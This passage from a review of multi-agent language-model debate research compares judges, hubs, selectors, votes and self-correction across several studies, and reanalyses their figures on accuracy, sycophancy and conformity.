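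The most likely explanation is that the experiment scored undecided peer debates as wrong and the judge made a difference only in those debates. If so, most of the judge's advantage with two debaters comes from giving any answer at all. With two Qwen debaters, a coin flip would have raised accuracy by about 4.2 points, compared with 4.5 for the judge. Across the three two-debater groups on MMLU Pro, the judge was right in 147 of 253 undecided debates, or 58%. With three debaters, the judge did much better than chance, but few debates were undecided.

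With two Qwens and a Llama, the judge had a higher collapse rate than the peers on both benchmarks, but the judged debates were more accurate. This may be because the peers' rate covers every debate that began with a disagreement and a right answer, while the judge's rate seems to cover only the harder ones still undecided at the end.

If this reading is correct, the judge never overruled a majority. A judge's main advantage over a vote should be that it can side with one correct agent against two wrong ones, but the experiment gives no evidence that this happened.

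### A third debater or a judge

Yao and colleagues' results also let us compare two ways of using a third agent. Two Qwens with a Qwen judge scored 71.1% on MMLU Pro, against 72.1% for three Qwens that voted. On CommonsenseQA, the design with a judge scored higher, at 86.7% against 85.6%. These differences are too small to show much about which design is better, but a judge uses less compute than a third debater because it responds once instead of in every round.

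The Llama results are harder to interpret because the judge was Qwen, which did slightly better than Llama on these tests. Two Llamas with a Qwen judge scored 65.6% on MMLU Pro, 2.7 points above Llama alone but below Qwen alone. The same was true of three Llamas, and of both groups on CommonsenseQA. Asking Qwen the questions directly would have worked at least as well as using it as a judge.

Two Qwens with a judge beat a single Qwen by 4.6 points on MMLU Pro, but very little of that gain seems to come from the judge's skill. Settling the undecided debates by coin toss would have given 70.8%, still 4.3 points above the single agent. Discussion may have improved the debaters' answers, but the single agent got only one attempt. The comparison didn't include a vote among independent samples, so it can't show whether the extra compute would have raised accuracy as much without discussion.

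### Agreeable debaters and agreeable judges

Yao and colleagues blame the collapses on sycophancy. To test this, they wrote eight system prompts and tried every combination of them in two-agent debates without a judge. The prompts ranged from "troublemaker", which told an agent to put accuracy first even if that meant disagreeing, to "peacemaker", which told it to please the other agents even if that made its answers less accurate.

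Pairing very agreeable agents usually gave the worst results. On CommonsenseQA, two Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9% across 45 prompt combinations, and 83.6% without these prompts. A Qwen agent and a Llama agent scored between 79.0% and 82.1% across 81 combinations, and did best when both were troublemakers. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 points, for a Llama agent and a Qwen agent on MMLU Pro.

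Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers and troublemakers, but the evidence for this is weak. The best of 45 combinations beat the ordinary prompt by only a quarter of a point, and picking the best of so many on the same questions will usually produce a gain that small by chance. On CommonsenseQA, even the best combinations scored below the 85.5% that Qwen scored alone.

When Yao and colleagues gave the eight levels to the judge instead, accuracy hardly changed. They take this as a sign that centralised debate is resilient to sycophancy. But a judge that matters only in undecided debates can do little to lower accuracy. In the three-Qwen debates on MMLU Pro, 11 were undecided, and getting all of them wrong would have lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

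They also had GPT-5-mini score how sycophantic each agent was. Debaters with higher scores abandoned correct answers more often (a correlation of 0.90), and judges with higher scores chose wrong answers more often (0.64). The scoring method partly produces these correlations, because GPT-5-mini was told to count an agent as sycophantic if it changes its response to match the others without reasoning independently. An agent that gives up a right answer for a peer's wrong one will often fit that description.

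"Collapse" is also a misleading name for much of what happened. On about 10% of the MMLU Pro questions, the two-agent debates started with one agent right and did not end in agreement on the right answer. By the reconstruction above, the two Qwens still disagreed at the end, with one of them right, on 83 of the 1,000 questions. Most of their failures were therefore probably unresolved disagreements rather than agreements on a wrong answer. In some of these, the agents may even have swapped answers, which is possible when they write at the same time.

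Sycophancy did increase over the rounds, and Yao and colleagues recommend stopping after two or three. Their main experiments ran for five.

### A hub that writes the answer

Choi and colleagues compared a central agent, or hub, with five peers that all read each other's answers and with a vote among five agents that never communicated. The main tests used two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with two rounds of revision for the hub and the peers.

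| Task | Qwen: hub | Qwen: peers | Qwen: vote only | Llama: hub | Llama: peers | Llama: vote only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 43.0 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.0 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | 73.0 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 64.0 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| MMLU, medicine | 81.6 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 69.5 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| MMLU, formal logic | 47.6 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 38.1 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 81.0 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 60.0 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
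| CommonsenseQA | 85.7 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 74.0 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 46.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 48.0 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Average | 65.5 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 60.9 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

On HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. On HH-RLHF, it picks the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. Every method scored close to 50% on HH-RLHF, which is what guessing would give.

With Qwen, arithmetic and GSM8K account for 84% of the gap between hub and peers. On the other five tasks, the peers led by an average of 1.8 points, and most of that lead came from ten questions in formal logic. The arithmetic test had only 100 questions, all of the form "What is the result of a + b × c + d − e ÷ f?", but it has the same weight in the average as any other task.

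The vote's lead over the Qwen peers comes from the same two tasks. On the other five, the peers scored 1.3 points higher than the vote.

Llama's results are stronger evidence against the hub. The peers beat the hub on six of the seven tasks, and still led by 6.8 points on average when the two maths tasks were excluded. More rounds made Llama's hub worse. By the fifth round, its average had fallen to 56.7%, and its medical score had fallen from 69.5% to 58.5%.

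An appendix to the paper helps to explain why the hub lost. It lists the average accuracy of the individual peers after each round, before they voted:

| After two rounds, average of seven tasks | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| An individual peer | 64.9 | 61.1 |
| The hub | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| A vote among the five peers | 73.8 | 69.3 |

The hub was about as accurate as an individual peer. Peer debate did better because it ended with a vote among five answers, while the hub apparently ended with one answer. In arithmetic, an individual Qwen peer was right 48.8% of the time after two rounds, but a vote among the five was right 76% of the time because their mistakes often differed. This is a good reason not to let one agent write the final answer, but we learn little from it about a judge who reads a debate and chooses among the answers.

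The hub's 43% on arithmetic is still strange, because a Qwen agent working alone was right 81.4% of the time. Passing on one agent's first answer at random would have scored almost twice as high. The peers also did worse than an agent working alone, with their average accuracy falling to 54.0% after one exchange. Choi and colleagues don't establish whether the agents made new arithmetic mistakes or whether something else about the revised responses lowered the scores.

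The way software reads the answers can certainly change the result. Choi and colleagues rescored Qwen's GSM8K results using the method from Du's original work:

| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | One agent | Vote only | Peer debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi's method of reading answers | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 |
| Du's method | 66.2 | 67.0 | 75.3 |

Whether debate beats or loses to the vote depends on which of the two methods is used. Choi and colleagues reduced errors in reading answers by telling agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, so their figures are probably more reliable. But they also report an odd result, in which the much larger Qwen2.5-32B, working alone, scored 75.7% on GSM8K, below the 87.1% of the 7-billion-parameter version.

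With that larger model, the hub scored 80.0% on GSM8K, against 94.0% for the peers and 94.3% for the vote. On HellaSwag, the three scores were within half a point of each other. The hub also scored lowest on GSM8K when the smaller Qwen agents had different personas, with 59.3% against 80.3% for the peers and 93.7% for the vote.

One of Choi and colleagues' experiments suggests that debates often produce correct answers that the ordinary vote misses and a good judge could pick out. In this experiment, once an agent gave the correct answer, it kept that answer for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, the average for Qwen was 82.9%, six points above the vote without discussion. Two practical substitutes, which don't require knowing the correct answer, were less successful. Agents either kept an answer if it matched the majority or adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both methods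 reached about 76% after two rounds, slightly below the vote without discussion.

### A selector against a debate

Lin and colleagues tested a different task, choosing between two finished solutions. Their system, Agora-Opt, turns a written business problem into equations and then into code for a solver, a program that finds the best solution to those equations. Two teams, one running on GPT-4o and the other on DeepSeek-V3, each produce a complete solution. If either team's code fails or their results differ by more than a set tolerance, the teams read each other's equations and code, revise their own, and run the new code. If they still disagree after three rounds, the system takes the solution that changed least between the last two rounds.

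In one problem, a company wants the cheapest mixture of two brands of paint that come in cans. DeepSeek-V3 allowed fractions of a can and got a cost of $68.06, while GPT-4o required whole cans and got $78.00. After reading each other's work, they swapped positions. They swapped back in the next round, and both settled on whole cans only in the third. The solver couldn't resolve the disagreement because both programs ran successfully. It can find errors in code and calculate the result of a set of equations, but it can't check whether the equations describe the right problem.

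For the comparison with a judge, Lin and colleagues replaced the debate with a selector. They tried two, DeepSeek-V3 itself and GenPRM, a model trained to evaluate this kind of work. On OPT-Principled, a set of difficult problems, they traced what happened to each pair of solutions. The figures are percentages of all the problems:

| Teams' first solutions | Share of problems | Solved by debate | Solved by GenPRM selector | Solved by DeepSeek selector |
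|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| One right | 30 | 26 | 23 | 16 |
| Both wrong | 34 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 59 | 52 |

A perfect selector could have solved at most 66% of the problems, the 36% that both teams got right plus the 30% that only one did. Debate reached 70% by solving some problems that both teams had first got wrong. These corrections account for eight points of its 11-point lead over GenPRM.

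The real selectors also scored well below what a perfect selector would have. When only one team was right, DeepSeek-V3 chose correctly in 16 of 30 cases, barely better than chance. Always taking the DeepSeek team's solution would have been right in 24 of those cases and would have beaten both selectors overall. On another benchmark, IndustryOR, the DeepSeek team alone also beat both selectors, scoring 71% against their 65% and 70%, while debate scored 74%. On a third, ComplexLP, debate led the better selector by less than a point.

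These accounts imply that the GPT-4o team solved 42% of OPT-Principled and the DeepSeek team 60%, but the paper's accuracy table lists 32% and 63%. If the GPT-4o team solved 32%, the two teams can't both have been right on 36%. The reasoning behind the ceiling still holds, but the 66% figure may be wrong.

Debate also had an advantage over the selectors because the debaters could rewrite their solutions and run the new code up to three times, while the selectors could only choose a solution. To show that discussion made the difference, Lin and colleagues would have needed to let each team revise and rerun its own work without seeing the other's.

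Agora-Opt also keeps a store of past work, and that may have mattered more than the debate. It saves solved problems, repaired code, and records of how earlier debates ended. The paper says that the teams in the selector comparison used the saved solutions. It doesn't mention the other two stores there, but elsewhere it gives results for debate without them:

| Method | ComplexLP | IndustryOR | OPT-Principled |
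|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all three stores | 81.1 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Debate, without past debates | 80.2 | 72.0 | 67.0 |
| Debate, saved solutions only | 76.6 | 64.0 | 59.0 |
| GenPRM selector | 79.3 | 70.0 | 59.0 |

If the selectors' candidates came from teams with saved solutions only, the third row is the fair comparison. Debate would then have tied with GenPRM on OPT-Principled and scored lower than it on the other two.

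### The experiment still missing

The judge in Yao and colleagues' experiment broke ties, which was useful mainly because two agents can't settle a tie by voting. Choi and colleagues' results are a reason not to replace several answers with one written by a hub. Lin and colleagues' selectors never saw a debate, so their losses are evidence about choosing between finished solutions. None of these experiments shows whether a judge that has read a debate decides better than a vote among the same debaters.

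An experiment by Xiong and colleagues (2023), which Tillmann describes, comes closest to testing whether a judge helps. When debates ended without consensus, a judge did better than a majority vote. This supports using a judge when agents can't agree, as Yao's results do, but doesn't show that a judge should replace a vote that has a clear winner.

*Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) includes a peer debate that ends in a vote, another that stops early if the agents agree, and a debate with a judge, all with three agents on the same model. But the debaters in the judged version also have to argue for and against, so a difference in accuracy could come from the assigned sides rather than the judge. This gap in the research matters because debate designs use both ways of deciding. Motger and colleagues found a majority vote in 46.4% of designs and a judge's evaluation of the arguments in 13.4%.

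To fill the gap, researchers could run each debate once, save the transcript, and work out what each of these rules would have decided:

- a vote among the first answers
- a vote among the last answers, with a random choice if there is a tie
- a judge who sees only the last answers
- a judge who reads the whole transcript and can overrule the majority

The debates would be identical, so any difference would have to come from the final decision. Comparing the two judges would show whether the arguments help. The judge should run on the debaters' model and also answer each question alone, to show whether it does as well without the debate. Another comparison should use the judge's token budget to add another independent answer to the vote.

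The most informative debates would be those that end two to one, because the judge could then replace a wrong majority answer with a right one, or the reverse. When all three agents agree, a judge who has to pick one of their answers can't change the result, so the experiment would need many questions to produce enough split decisions. It would also need several judges, because a judge's prior beliefs affect the outcome. When Carro and colleagues gave model judges true or false beliefs about a topic before a debate, hearing the debate raised the accuracy of those with true beliefs by 4.0 to 7.9 points and lowered the accuracy of those with false beliefs by 1.7 to 12.6 points.

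## Does discussion add anything to a vote?

Choi and colleagues found that a vote without discussion beat their peer debate by about three points on average. They also offer a mathematical explanation of why discussion should add nothing. Even if it is only partly right, the explanation is useful because it shows what a debate would have to do to beat a vote.

### Agents that only count answers

In this model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer to the question. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total, so an agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one is right with probability 3/5. (In the full version, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities, and then draws its answer from that set. The shares are the averages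 of these draws.)

When an agent reads a round of answers, including its own, it adds one to the count of each answer for every agent that gave it:

$$\alpha_{i,t} = \alpha_{i,t-1} + c_{i,t}$$

Here $\alpha_{i,t}$ lists agent $i$'s counts after round $t$, and $c_{i,t}$ lists how many of the agents it read gave each answer. Let $p$ be the agent's belief in the right answer, meaning that answer's share of its counts. Let $A$ be its total count before reading and $n$ the number of answers it reads. If the agents it reads have the same belief on average as it does, it can expect $np$ of those answers to be right. Its expected new belief is then

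$$\mathbb{E}[p_t \mid \text{past}] = \frac{A\,p_{t-1} + n\,p_{t-1}}{A+n} = p_{t-1}$$

A sequence like this is a martingale, which means that its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its current value. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example. An agent's belief will change during the debate, but on average it gets no closer to the right answer.

The condition about average beliefs holds when identical agents all read each other, as in the standard peer debate, but it can fail in a ring. Suppose four agents in a ring start with counts of 1 and 1, and only one of them gives the right answer. After the first exchange, the three agents that could see this answer have a belief of 2/5, and the fourth has 1/5. The fourth agent has better-informed neighbours, so its belief should rise, while its neighbours' beliefs should fall. These changes cancel because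 every agent in a ring has the same number of readers, so the group's average should stay the same.

### How an exchange can make the vote worse

Suppose five agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. At least three of the five are right 68.3% of the time, which is the accuracy of a majority vote before any discussion. Each agent then reads all five answers, which raises its total count from five to ten.

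| Right answers among the five | Chance of this | Each agent's new belief | Chance that the next vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.30 | 16.3% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.40 | 31.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.50 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.60 | 68.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.70 | 83.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.80 | 94.2% |

If we weight each row by its probability, the average belief is still 0.60, but the next vote is right only 66.7% of the time. The vote gets worse because the agents now tend to be wrong together. If only one agent was right at first, all five agents' beliefs drop to 0.40, and the next vote will probably be wrong. A second exchange lowers the vote's accuracy to 66.2%.

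The effect reverses if the agents start with counts of 2 and 3. A vote is then right 31.7% of the time before the exchange and 33.3% after it. In this model, discussion makes a vote behave more like a single agent, so it lowers accuracy when the vote is better than a single agent and raises it when the vote is worse.

Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for essentially all of the benefit of debate. But their theorem is about the average agent, which can improve without making the vote more accurate. If each of the five agents simply adopted the majority's answer, each agent's accuracy would rise from 60% to 68.3%, but the vote's accuracy would stay at 68.3%. Better individual answers after a discussion are therefore not enough to show that the discussion helped.

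### How well the model fits

If the model is right, the average agent should be as accurate after five exchanges as it was alone. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Task | Agent working alone | After one exchange | After five exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 54.0 | 49.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 77.4 | 72.9 |
| MMLU, medicine | 78.7 | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| MMLU, formal logic | 49.0 | 49.4 | 40.5 |
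| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 46.1 | 45.6 |

The model fits the results for medicine, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA well. Choi and colleagues describe the results as essentially flat, but accuracy in formal logic fell by nine points between the first exchange and the fifth. Their graph also starts after the first exchange, so it leaves out the largest falls, which were in arithmetic and GSM8K. The large departures from the model are all downward, so they don't strengthen the case for debate.

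They also ran a more direct test on formal logic, using sparse debates. They took the agents' accuracy at one point in a debate, ran the next round five times from there, and averaged the results. In six such comparisons, covering Qwen and Llama, the average stayed within 2.3 points of the starting accuracy and was slightly higher in five. This supports the model better than the graph does, though only for one subject.

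The model's most important omission is that its agents only count answers and can't weigh the arguments for them. They give a careful proof the same weight as a bad guess, and they can't combine two wrong answers into a right one, as ChatGPT did in the file-download problem when it used part of Bard's working. Defenders of debate say that discussion adds these abilities. If agents found correct arguments more convincing than incorrect ones, their beliefs would drift towards the right answer, and the theorem would no longer apply.

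### Protecting correct answers

Choi and colleagues created such a drift artificially with the rule described earlier, which makes an agent keep a correct answer once it has given one. On formal logic, this raised accuracy to 68.3% after five rounds, compared with 54.0% for the vote.

Part of this gain is luck, however. On HH-RLHF, where there are two options and every ordinary method scored about the same as guessing, protecting correct answers raised the score to 59.7%. An agent that guesses again in every round will eventually guess right, and the rule then stops it from changing its answer. The result therefore overestimates how much knowledge a debate brings out.

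In arithmetic, the protected debate scored 94%, while the plain vote scored 99%. Protecting individual answers doesn't always protect the group's answer. Suppose two of five agents are right and the other three each have a different wrong answer. The right answer wins the first vote, with two votes to one for each wrong answer. If the other three then settle on the same wrong answer, the right answer loses three to two, even though neither correct agent has changed its answer.

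The practical versions of the rule favour the majority's answer. Rules that do this mostly reproduce the result of the vote, so it isn't surprising that these versions did no better than the vote.

### Peer influence or just being asked again

An agent in a debate may change its answer because of what the other agents wrote, or just because the prompt asked it to think again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. On 1,040 questions where the agents had disagreed, each agent then answered again under three conditions: without seeing anything from its peers, after seeing their answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. Each agent started from the same first answer in all three conditions.

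| | First answers | Asked again alone | With peers' answers | With peers' reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that changed their answer, disputed questions | not applicable | 37.0% | 46.9% | 50.6% |
| Accuracy of individual agents, disputed questions | 36.9% | 42.2% | 44.5% | 45.9% |
| Accuracy of the vote, all questions | 76.22% | 77.35% | 77.18% | 77.35% |
| Tokens per question | 3,500 | 4,469 | 4,522 | 7,019 |

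More than a third of the agents changed their answers without reading anything from a peer. Counting every change during a debate as peer influence would therefore overstate that influence considerably.

Compared with asking the agents again alone, showing them their peers' reasoning made them 3.7 points more accurate individually but did not improve the vote. It turned 107 wrong group answers into right ones and 107 right ones into wrong ones, while using 57% more tokens. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in the vote's accuracy is ±0.59 points, so any real gain from this kind of exchange is probably very small.

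Hao and colleagues also classified the changes by their apparent cause. They attributed a change to the peers' answers only if the agent had kept its first answer when asked again alone, and to the peers' reasoning only if it had also kept that answer after seeing the peers' answers.

| What the agent changed its answer after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
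| Being asked again | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing the peers' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Seeing the peers' reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 |

The last row is the most relevant to the case for debate because it covers the agents that changed their answers only in response to arguments. Those changes introduced slightly more errors than they corrected. This isn't a perfectly fair test of the arguments, since agents that had already kept their answers twice may have been right more often than the others, leaving fewer errors to correct.

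Another of their comparisons deals with this problem better. It compares wrong agents that had at least one correct peer with agents that were right to begin with, adjusting for how many peers supported each agent's first answer. After seeing only their peers' answers, 33.1% of the wrong agents adopted the right answer, and 24.4% of the right agents adopted a wrong one. Right answers therefore had an advantage, which the counting model leaves out. When the agents could also read their peers' reasoning, the two rates rose to 40.4% and 32.1%. The reasoning made right and wrong answers more persuasive by about the same amount, so the advantage of right answers did not grow.

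The number of peers on each side made a much larger difference. Hao and colleagues constructed sets of four peer answers containing a known number of correct ones, and measured how often an agent then answered correctly:

| Correct answers among the four peers | Agent's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

In the counting model, each additional correct peer should raise accuracy by the same amount, but accuracy rose by 8.4 points with the first correct peer and by 47.2 with the second. The agents seem to follow the larger group more strongly than the model assumes. A lone correct peer rarely won against three wrong ones, though discussion would be most valuable in that situation. On the disputed questions, about half of the wrong agents that had kept their answer when asked again had no correct peer to learn from.

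The study tested one round of discussion among copies of an old model, and models differ greatly in how often they change their answers. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when asked again alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. The wording of the request also affects this rate. On science questions from GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

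Hao and colleagues also tried to reduce harmful conformity without using the correct answers. Their intervention made agents less likely to adopt their peers' answers, but it prevented corrections as well as errors and did not detectably improve accuracy. As in Choi's experiments, the main difficulty was identifying which answers to protect.

### Ten agents and the wrong reading material

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) includes a control that tests whether the content of the messages matters. In one version of the experiment, ten copies of a model answered a question, then revised their answers twice after reading their nine peers' responses. In the control, the agents read reasoning about unrelated problems instead. In a third version, called self-correction, each agent revised its own work alone. All three versions ended with a vote, so self-correction here uses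 ten agents and takes far more computation than one model checking its own answer.

The tests were GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with larger and less familiar ones, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of questions on college maths and physics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting. The researchers tested Qwen on 1,017 of the GSM-Hard problems, used 100 questions for each other combination of model and test, and ran everything three times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the tokens per question.

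| Test and model | One agent | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction | Tokens: debate | Tokens: self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
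| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Self-correction scored higher than debate in every row. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, mostly because the agents had to read each other's responses. In five of the six rows, agents also scored higher after reading solutions to unrelated problems than after reading their peers' comments on the actual problem. The unrelated solutions were coherent, so they may have reminded the agents of useful methods, but the peers' comments should have helped more.

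Qwen's GSM-Hard result shows why these controls are necessary. In the first round, at least one of the ten agents was right on only 39.7% of the problems, so no vote on the first answers could have scored higher. Debate raised the score to 58.8%, but the agents gained even more by revising alone. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore overstate the value of discussion.

Some of the gaps are uncertain. When the researchers raised Qwen's sampling temperature from 0.4 to 0.7, debate's six-point deficit on MMLU-Hard disappeared, and debate scored 61.7% against 60.0% for self-correction. The significance tests also count three runs on the same 100 questions as 300 separate questions, which makes small differences look more reliable than they are. For Llama, the difference was not significant on either test. The results are good evidence that these debates did not help. The evidence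 that they did harm is weaker, except with Ministral on GSM-Hard.

### Conformity and lost answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna blame the poor results on conformity, on agents abandoning correct answers, and on votes that reject correct answers. Their measurements, in percent, are:

| Test and model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Agents giving the majority's previous answer | Questions with at least one agent right | Lost in the vote |
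|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 6.9 | 18.8 | 73.4 | 64.5 | 5.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 70.0 | 10.7 | 26.5 | 53.0 | 32.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 10.9 | 8.0 | 58.4 | 48.7 | 9.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 12.9 | 18.9 | 85.5 | 74.3 | 13.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 14.8 | 17.7 | 80.5 | 81.0 | 19.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 21.4 | 15.8 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 24.3 |

They describe the middle column as a rate of sycophancy, meaning how often agents abandon their own reasoning to adopt the majority's answer. But according to notes on their later experiments, the measure counts every agent whose answer matches the majority's, whether or not it changed. An agent that was right from the start, along with most of its peers, would count as sycophantic. On MMLU-Hard, average agreement among the Qwen agents was already 87.2% before they had read anything, so 85.5% afterwards is no evidence that they gave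 in. Yao and colleagues' sycophancy scores had a similar problem.

Comparing debate with self-correction gives a better measure of conformity. With Qwen on GSM-Hard, agreement was 83.5% after debate and 73.0% after self-correction. Discussion made the agents agree more but did not make the group more accurate. With Llama, agreement was higher after debate than after self-correction by about 21 points on GSM-Hard and 16 on MMLU-Hard.

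Agents can correct a larger share of wrong answers than they abandon of right ones without becoming more accurate overall, because there may be more right answers to lose. Bertalanič and Fortuna call Qwen's exchanges on MMLU-Hard constructive because the agents corrected 18.9% of wrong answers and abandoned only 12.9% of right ones. But about 60 in every 100 agents were right, and 12.9% of those 60 is about eight agents, as is 18.9% of the other 40. The exchanges therefore produced almost no net change, as the martingale model predicts.

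On GSM-Hard, Qwen's agents changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. But they abandoned right answers almost as often when they revised alone (6.2%) as in debate (6.9%), so their peers may have had little influence on those errors.

Ministral's 70% on GSM-Hard is different. Its agents usually gave up a correct answer after reading their peers' answers, and debate was less accurate than a single agent. Persuasion can't explain all of the drop, because reading about unrelated problems also lowered the score, from 48.3% to 31.3%. The model seems to have trouble with long prompts in general. In an earlier run on MMLU-Hard with a limit of 350 tokens per answer, 82.2% of Ministral's answers in the last round of debate were cut off before the final answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens removed most of debate's apparent disadvantage on that test. The limit can't explain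 the GSM-Hard result, since fewer than 1% of the answers there were unreadable.

The last column of the table shows how often at least one agent was right but the group was wrong. On MMLU-Hard, these losses were larger under self-correction (21.0% for Qwen, 22.7% for Ministral and 41.7% for Llama), so they are not specific to debate. With ten agents and four options, at least one will often pick the right letter by chance, and a vote should not be expected to find it. Debate removed many of these minority answers. At least one Qwen agent was right on 87.7% of the questions after self-correction, compared with 74.3% after debate. This drop would be a serious loss for a system with a good judge, which could have picked out the right answer.

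The main experiments cover only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and models this small may be unusually bad at checking one another's reasoning. Bertalanič and Fortuna also ran a smaller test of Qwen2.5-32B on 100 GSM-Hard problems, where debate scored 58.6% and self-correction 63.0%. Agreement after debate reached 96.5%, and no group changed its answer in the last round, so that round used tokens without any benefit. This suggests that the problem isn't confined to the smallest models, but one test of one larger model can't establish how stronger models would behave.

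### When the group changes from right to wrong

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) compared votes before and after debate more directly. They formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, some using one model and others a mix. Each group debated for two rounds on 100 questions per task, and the researchers repeated this with five random seeds.

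| Task | Groups that improved | Groups that got worse | Average change in the vote, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0 | 10 | −3.4 |
| MMLU | 3 | 7 | −3.4 |
| GSM8K | 6 | 4 | +0.3 |

Wynn and colleagues report that agents often changed correct answers to incorrect ones after reading their peers' reasoning, and that they tended to agree with mistakes they should have challenged. They consider possible causes including sycophancy, social conformity and repeated revision itself.

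The averages combine very different results for strong and weak models. The score for three copies of GPT-4o-mini changed by less than one point on every task, well within the margin of error. Scores fell most in groups containing Mistral, the weakest model. On MMLU, three Mistral agents fell from 33.6% to 24.4%, about what guessing among four options would give. Following an early majority should not by itself cause so large a drop, so the Mistral agents probably also failed to understand the discussion.

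A majority of stronger models did not fully protect a group from losing accuracy through debate. When two copies of GPT-4o-mini debated with one weaker model, the accuracy of their vote fell by 0.8 to 2.2 points on CommonsenseQA and MMLU. Each drop is too small to be convincing alone, since the standard errors are often two points or more. Still, the results do not support the idea that two good agents will reliably correct a bad one and improve the vote.

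### Newer models that rarely change their minds

These studies mostly describe agents that change their answers too easily. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) found the opposite with newer models. Groups of two or three agents debated 50 survey questions about political and social issues, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Some groups used three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra. Others used three different GPT-5.6 models, or combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines.

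Qian varied the tone of the debate by telling agents to look for common ground, telling them to test each other's positions hard, or giving neither instruction. This had a large effect on what they wrote. With friendly instructions, agents wrote that they strongly agreed with their peer in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies, depending on the group. With hostile instructions, the range was 9.5% to 19.3%. But an agent's last choice was the same as its first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

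Forcing an agent to argue against its peer made little difference. The peer changed its choice in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% when neither agent was forced to disagree. Agents mostly switched after explicitly accepting an objection, although there were only 16 to 20 such concessions in each type of group.

Stating an answer seems to have made the models less likely to change it. Qian measured the probability that the two open-weight models would give the answer they had chosen. For Qwen3.8-27B, it rose from 45.9% before the model had stated its answer in the debate to 93.0% afterwards, and for Inkling from 77.7% to 98.7%. Later messages barely changed it. In Choi's model, an agent's own answer adds one to its counts, the same as any other agent's, but these language models appear to give their own answers much more weight.

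We can't tell from these results whether the debates made the agents more or less accurate. An opinion question has no correct answer, so an agent that keeps its choice might be holding on to a good judgement or ignoring a good objection. Qian says that the study doesn't evaluate the quality of the answers. The agents also agreed with one another much of the time even without instructions about tone, and an agent whose peers agree with it has no reason to switch. Hao's agents, by contrast, answered only questions on which they had disagreed. The low rate of switching therefore doesn't show that newer models are better at resisting bad arguments.

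A small experiment by Bertalanič and Fortuna provides some evidence on questions that have correct answers. They ran their debate with Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, in which the model thinks at length before answering. The agents changed 2.2% to 6.1% of their answers in each round, far fewer than agents using ordinary models did.

| Test | Vote on first answers | After debate | After self-correction |
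|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | 73.0 | 72.0 | 73.6 |
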